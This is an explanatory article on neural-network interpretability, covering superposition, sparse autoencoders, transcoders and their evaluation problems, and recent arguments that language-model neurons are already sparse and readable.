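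Sparse weights don't guarantee sparse activity. If each neuron has one incoming connection, from an input that is never zero, almost all the weights are zero, yet every neuron may be active. Dense weights don't rule out sparse activity either, since a large negative bias can keep even a neuron with many connections inactive on most inputs.

### The same activity can be sparse or dense

All these measures depend on the choice of units. In the earlier example of a layer of two neurons with activations of 3 and 4, both neurons are active and the population sparseness is only 0.04. If the same state is described by its values along two perpendicular directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the values are 5 and 0 and the population sparseness is 1. The claim that a layer is sparse therefore has no definite meaning unless the units are specified.

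Neuroscientists usually use "sparse coding" to mean that only a few neurons are active for any given input. Interpretability researchers who train sparse autoencoders mean that only a few features are active at once, though the neurons representing them may be densely active. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that this is sparse coding in the opposite direction. Localising behaviour to neurons requires sparseness among the neurons, in their activity or at least in their effects. Sparse features don't provide this, and their sparseness is what lets a network share each neuron among many features.

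### Five features in two dimensions

To show that training can produce superposition, Elhage and colleagues built very small networks that compress a list of features x into fewer numbers, h, and then try to recover the list:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a bias that can cancel small positive ones. Without the ReLU, the best network never stores more features than it has dimensions. With it, the number stored depended on how often the features were active. When five features were active most of the time, a two-dimensional network stored only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each was active only 5% of the time and all were equally important, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

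A simplified pentagon shows why rarity matters. Five features, A to E, are arrows of length 1 in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. Each is either on, with a value of 1, or off. The network's state is the sum of the arrows that are on. A feature is reported as on if the dot product of the state with its arrow exceeds 0.309, the cosine of 72 degrees.

| Features on | Reading for A | B | C | D | E | Reported |
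| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | A |
| A and B | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 | A and B |
| A and C | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B |

With only A on, its neighbours B and E reach the threshold but don't exceed it, so the method correctly reports only A. The spillover from one feature into the readings for others is called interference. When A and C are on, 144 degrees apart, each lowers the other's reading by 0.809, and the method misses both. Their arrows add up to one that points exactly along B, so the method reports B, which is off. A and C at full strength produce the same state as B at 0.618, so no method could distinguish the two cases from this state alone unless features were known to be always fully on or off. If all five features are on, the arrows cancel and the method reports nothing.

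Errors therefore occur only when at least two features are on together. If each of the five features is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, this happens on about 0.1% of inputs. If each is on 30% of the time, it happens on about 47%. Some combinations, such as A and B, are harmless, so the error rates are about 0.05% and 25%. Storing five features instead of two is well worth the errors in the first case, but probably not in the second.

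### How many features fit

With more dimensions there is room for many more directions that are nearly perpendicular. The theory of compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a few measurements, limits how far this can go. Suppose a network has m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. Reliable recovery requires a number of dimensions, d, of at least

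d ≥ C k log(m / k)

where C is a constant that depends on the details. Adding possible features is cheap, but adding active ones is expensive. With a million features and ten active, doubling the list to two million raises the bound by 6%. Going from ten active features to fifty raises it by 330%.

For a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. But Elhage and colleagues note that k usually isn't fixed. If each feature is active with probability p, adding features raises the average number active at once, so the number that fit grows only in proportion to d. Ignoring a constant factor, 1 / (p log(1/p)) features fit per dimension, which is about 22 if each is active 1% of the time and 145 if each is active 0.1% of the time.

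The bound also assumes a clever recovery method, such as searching for the smallest set of features that could have produced the state. A neuron in the next layer can't do this, because it only computes a weighted sum and then a simple function of it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore separates two claims that researchers had often treated as one: that a layer stores features as directions, and that a fixed linear probe can read each of them. It proves that if every probe has to be accurate for every possible combination of k features, the number of dimensions needed is almost proportional to k², and about k² log m is enough. Each of the k active features may contribute only 1/k of the tolerable error, because the contributions could all have the same sign and add up. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe barely reduces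 the number of dimensions needed.

That requirement is very strict. In high dimensions, interference from different features usually has mixed signs and mostly cancels. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for a typical combination of features stored in random directions, linear probes succeed with high probability if

d ≥ (2k / ε²) ln(2m / δ)

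where ε is the largest acceptable error in any reading and δ is the chance of exceeding it. (This version leaves out noise from other sources.) With a million features, ten of them active, an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, about 1,530 dimensions are enough. With fifty active, about 7,650 are enough. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, so whether a million features would fit comfortably depends on how many are active at once, which nobody has measured without first assuming a particular set of features.

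These calculations treat features as unrelated, but real ones often occur together, and that can make interference useful. In the pentagon, the network could put two features that often occur together in neighbouring directions, where it reads both correctly, and put features that rarely occur together 144 degrees apart. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words that appear together in passages of Wikipedia. Related words ended up in similar directions, so "December" helped the network to reconstruct "Christmas". This was more common when the compression was severe or when training penalised large weights. These similar directions do not fit the usual picture of superposition, in which features are spread as far apart as possible, and they make it harder to tell where one feature ends and another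 begins.

### What else the search for features assumes

Whether a search for features works depends not only on their sparsity but also on how they combine, what shape they have, and whether there is a single correct list of them.

The sparse coding objective rebuilds each state as a sum, so it assumes that features add linearly. If v(A) is the network's state for A alone, then v(A and B) should equal v(A) + v(B). In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this in an image model with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together. The sum of the first two states was similar to the third, and the same held for photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together. In ten further examples, the similarity was reliably above a baseline in the model's activations but not in the raw pixels. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small and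 the objects are easy to separate. Cosine similarity, the measure used, also ignores length, so a model that averaged the two states would score the same as one that added them.

Networks could in principle combine features in other ways. Elhage and colleagues give a formula that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t is 0.352. The first digit after the decimal point gives x rounded down to one decimal place, and the remaining digits give y. No fixed direction represents y, because a small change in t usually changes only y but sometimes also moves x to its next value. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks often encode values this way, because approximating the rounding would require very steep functions.

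Even an apparent failure of linearity may come from choosing the wrong features. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda describes a model trained to predict moves in the game Othello. Linear probes had failed to read whether a square held a black or a white piece. They succeeded when Nanda used them to read whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. The model predicts moves for both colours, so that distinction is more useful for its task.

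Most dictionaries also assume that each feature is one-dimensional, meaning it has a single direction and a single strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. A circle takes up two dimensions, and it can't be split into two separate features because its coordinates depend on each other and are usually both non-zero. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a point with a horizontal coordinate of 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0. A dictionary of single directions has to cover the circle with several entries, each of which may look like a separate feature.

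Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the models use them to add days and months. Feucht and colleagues disagree about how the calculation works, at least in Llama 3.1 8B, where they found ordinary addition followed by a conversion. Either way, circular features can still add linearly, with each contributing a point in a plane to the sum instead of a point on a line.

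Finally, researchers who search for "the" features assume that one fixed list exists. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They give the example of objects that each have one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six features can describe these objects, with two active at a time, or nine can, one for each combination such as "blue square", with only one active. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions with a strength of 1, the L1 penalty for a blue square is 2 with two separate features and √2, or about 1.41, with a single "blue square" feature. Training with this penalty therefore favours the nine composites whenever the dictionary has room for them, even if the network itself computes colour and shape separately.

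*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the fixed list with a theorem. Suppose that a network's states are exact sums of at most K features from a well-behaved list, and that the data include every combination of K features, at strengths that vary independently. Then no other such list can describe the states with fewer active features, and any shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many. The theorem doesn't apply to the coloured shapes, where a longer list uses one active feature instead of two, because nothing is both red and blue, and "blue" and "square" always have the same strength.

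The disagreement therefore depends on whether real text is more like the data the theorem assumes or the coloured shapes. Text surely contains both free and fixed combinations, and trained dictionaries provide evidence for each side. Leask and colleagues split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany", while Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in a small dictionary reappeared in every larger one.

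### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one explanation for it. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But finding polysemantic neurons doesn't prove superposition, because they can arise in at least three other ways.

The features may be few enough to fit but point in directions that don't line up with the neurons. In the layer with activations of 3 and 4, two perpendicular features lie along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), so each neuron responds to both features although there are only two of them. A network may even have a good reason for such an arrangement. One way to multiply two numbers is

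xy = (x + y)² / 4 − (x − y)² / 4

A network that multiplies like this needs neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. A researcher who varied x and y separately would call all of them polysemantic, although each has one clear function.

The network may also store features nonlinearly. For example, a single neuron whose value is t from the packing formula would encode both x and y, and no choice of directions would separate them.

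Alternatively, a network may have no features in the relevant sense. A network that memorises arbitrary facts, such as a list of telephone numbers, could in principle store them as dense patterns of neurons being on or off, much as a computer stores data in bits. Each neuron would then be on for about half of the entries, and those entries would not need to have anything in common. The known constructions of this kind require extremely precise weights, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce them exactly.

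Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the features are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons, rotating the axes recovers them, and there are no more features than neurons. If the features are in superposition, recovering them requires a dictionary with more entries than there are neurons. If the model stores features nonlinearly, neither method will work until someone has decoded the scheme. If it has memorised patterns, a list of features would be little shorter than the list of facts. A neuron may also look polysemantic only because it tracks a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. For example, someone unfamiliar with thermodynamics might not recognise that a neuron responding to both rising temperature and the mixing of two gases is tracking entropy.

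## Whether learned dictionaries show that representations are sparse

Superposition would allow a language model to store many sparse features in each layer, but only measurements on real models can show whether it does. Researchers mostly make these measurements with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE has an encoder, which computes a strength for every feature in a dictionary, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths:

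f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e) and x′ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is a layer's activations on one token and x′ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_d is the direction of one learned feature, and each entry of f is that feature's strength. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, as in Olshausen and Field's cost. The penalty here is an L1 penalty on the strengths. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. TopK, a newer design, has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero.

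If a sparse autoencoder accurately reconstructs a layer's activations from a few features per token, those activations have a sparse description. Localising behaviour to those features also requires that the model's later computation depends on them and that each feature means the same thing wherever it is active.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

In the founding study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer language model. They used 8 billion data points and studied one dictionary, with 4,096 features, most closely. Of its features, 168 were never active on 100 million test examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million.

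Many of the features were much more specific than the neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. No neuron responded in the same way. The neuron most correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons had a weight of at least 0.1 in the feature's direction.

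To check that such features were typical, one member of the team scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons for interpretability, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 was fairly interpretable. Anthropic's model Claude also wrote descriptions of the features and neurons, then used them to predict which next tokens each would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

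The causal tests are stronger evidence, because the SAE's training used no information about what the model did with the activations. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding a feature at a high value made the model write the matching kind of text. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model from a different random initialisation. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the second model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron.

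These results show that a model can depend on directions that are far easier to interpret than its neurons. They are weaker evidence that the whole layer is sparse. Replacing the neurons' activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them preserved only 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction. A one-layer model is also an easy case, because its features affect the output almost linearly.

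### Larger dictionaries and transcoders

Researchers have since applied SAEs to much larger models. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 and one of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were ever active. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope includes more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so it does not measure how many features the model has. According to the Gemma Scope release, many of its learned features probably overlap.

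The quality of learned dictionaries has improved unevenly. The L1 penalty makes every feature's strength too small, and newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features instead. In a benchmark of more than 200 sparse autoencoders, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and interpretability scores in every design, but worsened other scores in most designs.

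A transcoder is a related network that takes an MLP layer's input and predicts its output through a sparse dictionary. It therefore imitates what the layer does, whereas an SAE describes the layer's state. If feature i has strength z_i and writes direction d_i, and a later feature j reads direction u_j, the direct contribution of i to j is

z_i × (d_i · u_j)

If feature i has a strength of 3 and the dot product is 0.5, feature i adds 1.5 to the input of feature j. Only the strength depends on the text, so researchers can calculate the dot product once from the transcoders' weights. With SAEs, the corresponding path runs through the MLP's nonlinear function, so the connection depends on the input.

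This simplicity is a property of the transcoder, and it applies to the model only as far as the transcoder imitates the model accurately. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs in GPT-2 and two Pythia models, but were worse at all six layers tested in Gemma 2 2B. "Attribution graphs" trace a model's answer through the features of cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can write to several later layers. The graphs also contain error nodes, which add back whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

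The same remainder qualifies one of the best results for sparse features. In Pythia-70M, circuits of about 100 SAE features explained most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. But Shi and colleagues note that removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the circuits worked only alongside activity that nobody had interpreted.

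### Sparsity that comes from the training

The main objection to using dictionaries as evidence that representations are sparse is that training rewards sparsity, so a sparse result proves little by itself. The same objection applies to Olshausen and Field's image patterns. Accurate reconstruction does not fully answer the objection, because a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation in its training data could rebuild each one perfectly from a single active feature, even if the data had no structure.

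The evidence has to come from comparisons. One is with principal component analysis, which describes activations using perpendicular directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs with 64 active features rebuilt activations better than 64 principal components did. However, they also found that the usual measure of accuracy, the share of variance explained, can be very misleading. In many models, a few enormous activations put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction almost perfectly, so its error on everything else is roughly

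unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w)

where w is that direction's share of the variance. In GPT-2, w is 0.97. An SAE that explains 99.6% of the total therefore misses 0.004 / 0.03, or about 13%, of the rest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction.

SAEs can reconstruct sparse data well while using the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. Because the data were sparse by construction, this failure is evidence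 against the method rather than against sparse coding, and it shows that good reconstruction doesn't prove the method worked.

They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping each feature's direction close to its random starting point. These restricted SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

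"Close" was a loose restriction, though, because a direction could rotate up to 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine similarity of 0.8). That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target that was perpendicular to it at the start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restricted SAEs had plenty of room to learn. Freezing the directions completely did more damage, lowering the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score from at least 0.72 to between 0.57 and 0.62.

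Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs. Some other tests do distinguish learned dictionaries from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used features to match equivalent terms, and compared the SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width and nearly the same average number of active features. On biomedical terms, the learned features scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards ranking the right match near the top.

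### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Another control randomises the language model instead of the dictionary. If an SAE finds features in the randomised model as good as those in the trained one, the features may reflect the text rather than anything the model does with it.

Bricken and colleagues tried this by shuffling their model's weights. The resulting features mostly responded to single tokens or to seemingly arbitrary sets of contexts. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that this contrast narrows in larger models. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe a sample of 100 features from each SAE, then tested whether the descriptions identified the tokens that activated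 each feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

Heap and colleagues also gave the trained model random noise in place of each token's usual embedding. Interpretability fell almost to chance and reconstruction was often far worse, so SAEs do not find a good sparse description of all activations. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since each word or topic is rare, and that a random network largely preserves this structure. If so, the activations of a random network may be sparse too. The random-network control would still show that a good sparse reconstruction is no evidence that the model learned a sparse code, but it wouldn't count against sparse coding or linear features.

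Defenders can point to differences between trained and random models that the standard scores miss. In trained models, features became less tied to individual tokens in later layers, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Shi and colleagues report a clearer contrast from models trained on chess games, where the true state of the board is known. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well SAE features could reconstruct the board, features from a trained model scored 0.85 and features from a random one 0.01. Ordinary linear probes scored 0.98, so the SAE had found real information about the game, but not all of it.

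### Errors that larger dictionaries do not remove

If activations were only sums of sparse features, a large enough dictionary should in principle rebuild them almost perfectly, but the error appears to level off above zero as dictionaries grow. Engels, Smith and Tegmark asked what this unexplained part, the "dark matter", consists of in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

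A linear map fitted to predict a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) error from the original activations in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Some of this linearly predictable error probably comes from features that the SAE's dictionary hasn't yet learned, because it shrinks as the dictionary grows. In the middle layers, the remaining error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. This remaining error also raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

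One suspect is the SAE's single-step encoder. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that solving for the strengths separately on each token cut the reconstruction error by 15% to 25% with the same dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that classifiers trained on codes solved in this way beat those trained on SAE codes. In Gemma 2 9B, however, Engels and colleagues found that a better solver reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. (A stronger solver has a drawback of its own. Bricken and colleagues avoided such methods partly because they might recover features that the model itself can't read.)

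The nonlinear error is evidence against the strong claim that the activations consist entirely of sparse, one-dimensional, linear features, but it doesn't show which part of that claim is false. Engels and colleagues argue that the error is unlikely to be a sum of features not yet learned. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error. The difference is fairly small and comes from one layer of one model.

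The same study also found support for linear features. If features point in nearly perpendicular directions and are either on or off, each active feature adds a fixed amount to the squared length of the activations, so a linear map should predict that length. It did so almost perfectly for the original activations, but much less well for the nonlinear error. Most of the activity may therefore consist of linear features, even if a remainder does not.

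### The performance that a reconstruction loses

Researchers often report how much of a model's performance survives when they replace the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The usual measure compares the resulting increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. If a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros, the SAE has recovered 95%. The score can be this high even when the reconstruction makes the model much worse, because zeroing a whole layer's residual stream destroys the model's performance. In this example, the increase of 0.5 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by 39%.

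The increase in loss from inserting a dictionary's reconstructions is more informative when expressed as the compute needed to train a model to the same loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that inserting reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE at one layer of GPT-4 raised its loss to about that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. A study that traces features through many layers has to insert many SAEs.

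More recent work has reduced the damage but usually reports it as loss, which is hard to convert into compute. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs without the dominant direction and added it back to the reconstruction, which reduced the increase in loss by up to 44%. Shi and colleagues report that training the SAE to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations cut the increase by more than half. Training on the predictions alone was less useful for interpretation, because the features changed between runs and the model reached its predictions through different computations.

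A large loss rules out the assumption that the part an SAE misses is noise. It isn't by itself evidence against sparse coding, because a dictionary that lacks many rare features would also cause one. Defenders reply that a dictionary can be useful without reconstructing everything, provided the features it finds are real. This is a reasonable defence of studying individual features, but those who rely on it give up the claim that those features account for the model.

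### Splitting and absorption

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. A larger dictionary can have several features where a smaller one has only one, which is called feature splitting. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three, of which one responded mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 that encoded readable text. With 16,384 features, there were many more.

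The split was meaningful, since the feature for digits correctly gave less support to another digit coming next. The model's tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a second digit token is less likely to follow. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of very specific features and that smaller dictionaries summarise it.

Absorption is harder to defend. Suppose a model has one feature for words beginning with S and another for "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but an SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the S direction into its snake feature and leaving the S feature off. This lowers the L1 penalty, just as a single "blue square" feature does. A researcher could easily miss that the S feature stays off for "snake". In the benchmark that Shi and colleagues describe, absorption became worse in larger dictionaries for every design except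 the Matryoshka SAE, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so the general features have to work without the specific ones.

Splitting and absorption are mainly evidence against the method, because training for sparsity can produce both even when the data are perfectly sparse and linear. Splitting also weakens the assumption that a single correct list of features exists. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* gives defenders some support on this point. It compared dictionaries for GPT-2 and Pythia and found that larger ones add entirely new features as well as variants of old ones.

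A technique that divides a model's weights into components, instead of its activations into features, provides further evidence that the method is responsible for the growth in active features. In a model with about 67 million parameters, the number of components in use stayed between roughly 6,500 and 7,000 as researchers increased the number available eightfold, while the number of active transcoder features grew with the dictionary. The components aren't fully reliable either, because an adversarial search found combinations of supposedly unimportant ones whose removal drastically changed the output.

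### Features that are active too often

Many learned features are not sparse. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether SAE training had created these features, they removed the features' directions from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they removed the same number of ordinary features instead, the new SAE did learn dense features. The density therefore comes from the model's activations.

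Some of these features track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant on every token. Others adjust the model's confidence through the same rescaling mechanism as the entropy neurons in GPT-2. Most of the densest features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Feature strengths in an SAE can't be negative, so the SAE needs two features to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative.

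Dense features are the most direct evidence that sparse coding doesn't describe everything in a layer. They are consistent with features being linear and one-dimensional, since each pair of opposite dense features lies along a single line. A defender of sparse coding can accept that a few dense directions carry information that is always needed, while thousands of sparse features carry the rest.

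Certain pairs in the middle layers are more troublesome because they seem to track the current topic, so their meaning changes with the text. One pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one side of a pair and asked a second language model to judge which topic the continuation resembled. For the 11 strongest pairs, the judge answered "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when it saw examples from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. Such a direction can be linear and affect the model's output even though no fixed label describes it.

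The method can also make density look worse than it is. The dominant direction that distorts the explained variance is dense and single, but a TopK SAE may rebuild it from several features. Suppose the direction is (1, 0). Two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of 5/6, add up to (1, 0) because their second components cancel. Removing one of them leaves (0.5, 0.67) or (0.5, −0.67), so the ablation does damage that has little to do with what the removed feature represents.

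This matters for localisation because researchers often select features by how much damage removing them causes. In five models where one direction dominated, Delisle and Tan found that between 43 and 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. An L1 penalty discourages these combinations of two features, because their strengths add up to 1.67 while a single aligned feature needs only 1. Adding the penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 6% to 95%. That result is evidence only against the method, but even after Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction, between a third and just over half of all the features in a dictionary still failed to recur.

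### Circles and other shapes

The circular features for days and months raise a different problem, because each one needs two coordinates. Four SAE features can represent a circle, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes. If the twelve months are evenly spaced and one lies on an axis, four months need one active feature and the other eight need two. The average L1 penalty on a circle of radius 1 is then 1.24. A dictionary with a separate feature for each month needs one active feature per month, and the penalty is 1. Training therefore favours twelve narrow features if the dictionary has room for them, even though the model may be using the circle as a whole.

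Circles are evidence against one-dimensional features, but they are compatible with a broader form of sparse coding. A model needs its circle of months only on the small share of tokens that concern months, so the circle is sparse as a group even though its two coordinates are usually active together. Dictionaries can still be useful for finding circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found theirs by grouping SAE features with similar directions and examining the space that each group spans. Localisation would then have to treat the group as the unit, because removing only the "August" feature would leave a gap in a circle that the model uses for every month.

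Engels and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained on artificial tasks, that store features in "onion-like" layers that no linear subspace contains. Such features would be evidence against linearity itself. A dictionary that reconstructs activations by adding directions could not represent one of these features as a single unit, however many entries it had.

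## Whether a model's own neurons are already sparse and readable

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because neurons seemed too hard to interpret directly. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons in newer language models and found them much easier to work with than expected. If they are right, researchers could avoid the reconstruction errors, feature splitting and feature absorption that come with dictionaries, because neurons are part of the model, whereas a dictionary only approximates it.

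The dispute over this claim mixes up three questions: how many neurons matter to a prediction, whether a short description fits each neuron, and whether each neuron serves only one behaviour. The sparse coding premise requires the neurons that matter to be few and easy to label, and the specialisation premise requires each of them to serve one behaviour. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* makes a similar distinction among five criteria that researchers use for calling a unit monosemantic, including having a short description and having a single causal role. It points out that a unit can meet one criterion and fail another.

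### Subject–verb agreement in 200 neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The researchers ranked the units by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones, and fixed the rest at their averages. They then calculated two scores on 40 new pairs:

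faithfulness = (m_C − m_∅) / (m_M − m_∅)

completeness = (m_rest − m_∅) / (m_M − m_∅)

Here m is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. The subscripts stand for the model with only the circuit running (C), with everything except the circuit running (rest), with all units at their averages (∅), and intact (M). If m is 4 in the intact model, 0 with all units at their averages, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.2 without it, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A good circuit has a faithfulness close to 1 and, despite the name, a completeness close to 0. Faithfulness corresponds to sufficiency and completeness to necessity.

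A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both, so neurons were about as sparse as SAE features on this task. Earlier comparisons had found neurons much less sparse. Arora and colleagues closed the gap by changing where they measured the neurons and how they ranked them.

Earlier studies had usually measured the MLP layer's output, after the down-projection by the matrix W₂. In Llama-3.1-8B, W₂ turns 14,336 activations into an update of 4,096 numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of all the activations, so the contribution of one important neuron is spread over thousands of output coordinates, and a researcher has to keep most of them to preserve it. Measuring the activations before the down-projection keeps the neurons separate, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

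Researchers had mostly ranked units with integrated gradients. This method moves a unit in steps from its activation on one sentence to its activation on the paired sentence, averages the slope of m over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. It can be noisy in deep models, and it needs many steps to be accurate. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a fixed number. For example, Llama's activation function is x·σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. At x = −2, its value is −0.24 and its slope is −0.09. Multiplying x by the slope gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. RelP instead fixes σ(−2) at 0.12 and multiplies it by x, which gives the true value of −0.24. Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

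The result is strong evidence that neurons had been at an unfair disadvantage, but it covers an easy case. The sentences came from four templates, and the right answer depended on a single grammatical distinction. The main comparison also used only one family of SAEs. (The count of 200 treats the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two, so the number of different neurons may be smaller.)

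Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one that prompts the model to name a capital. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state instead.

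Readable neurons therefore carry some of the steps in this reasoning. The experiment tells us less about how readable the whole circuit is, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Cammarata's argument

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can study most neurons directly, and that the field, himself included, had misread the original evidence for polysemantic neurons and superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find some of that evidence. He calls his view a working hypothesis.

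One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron because it responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He also reinterprets a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across several dog neurons. Researchers had thought the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons that later neurons could decode. Cammarata says that no later neuron decodes this combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

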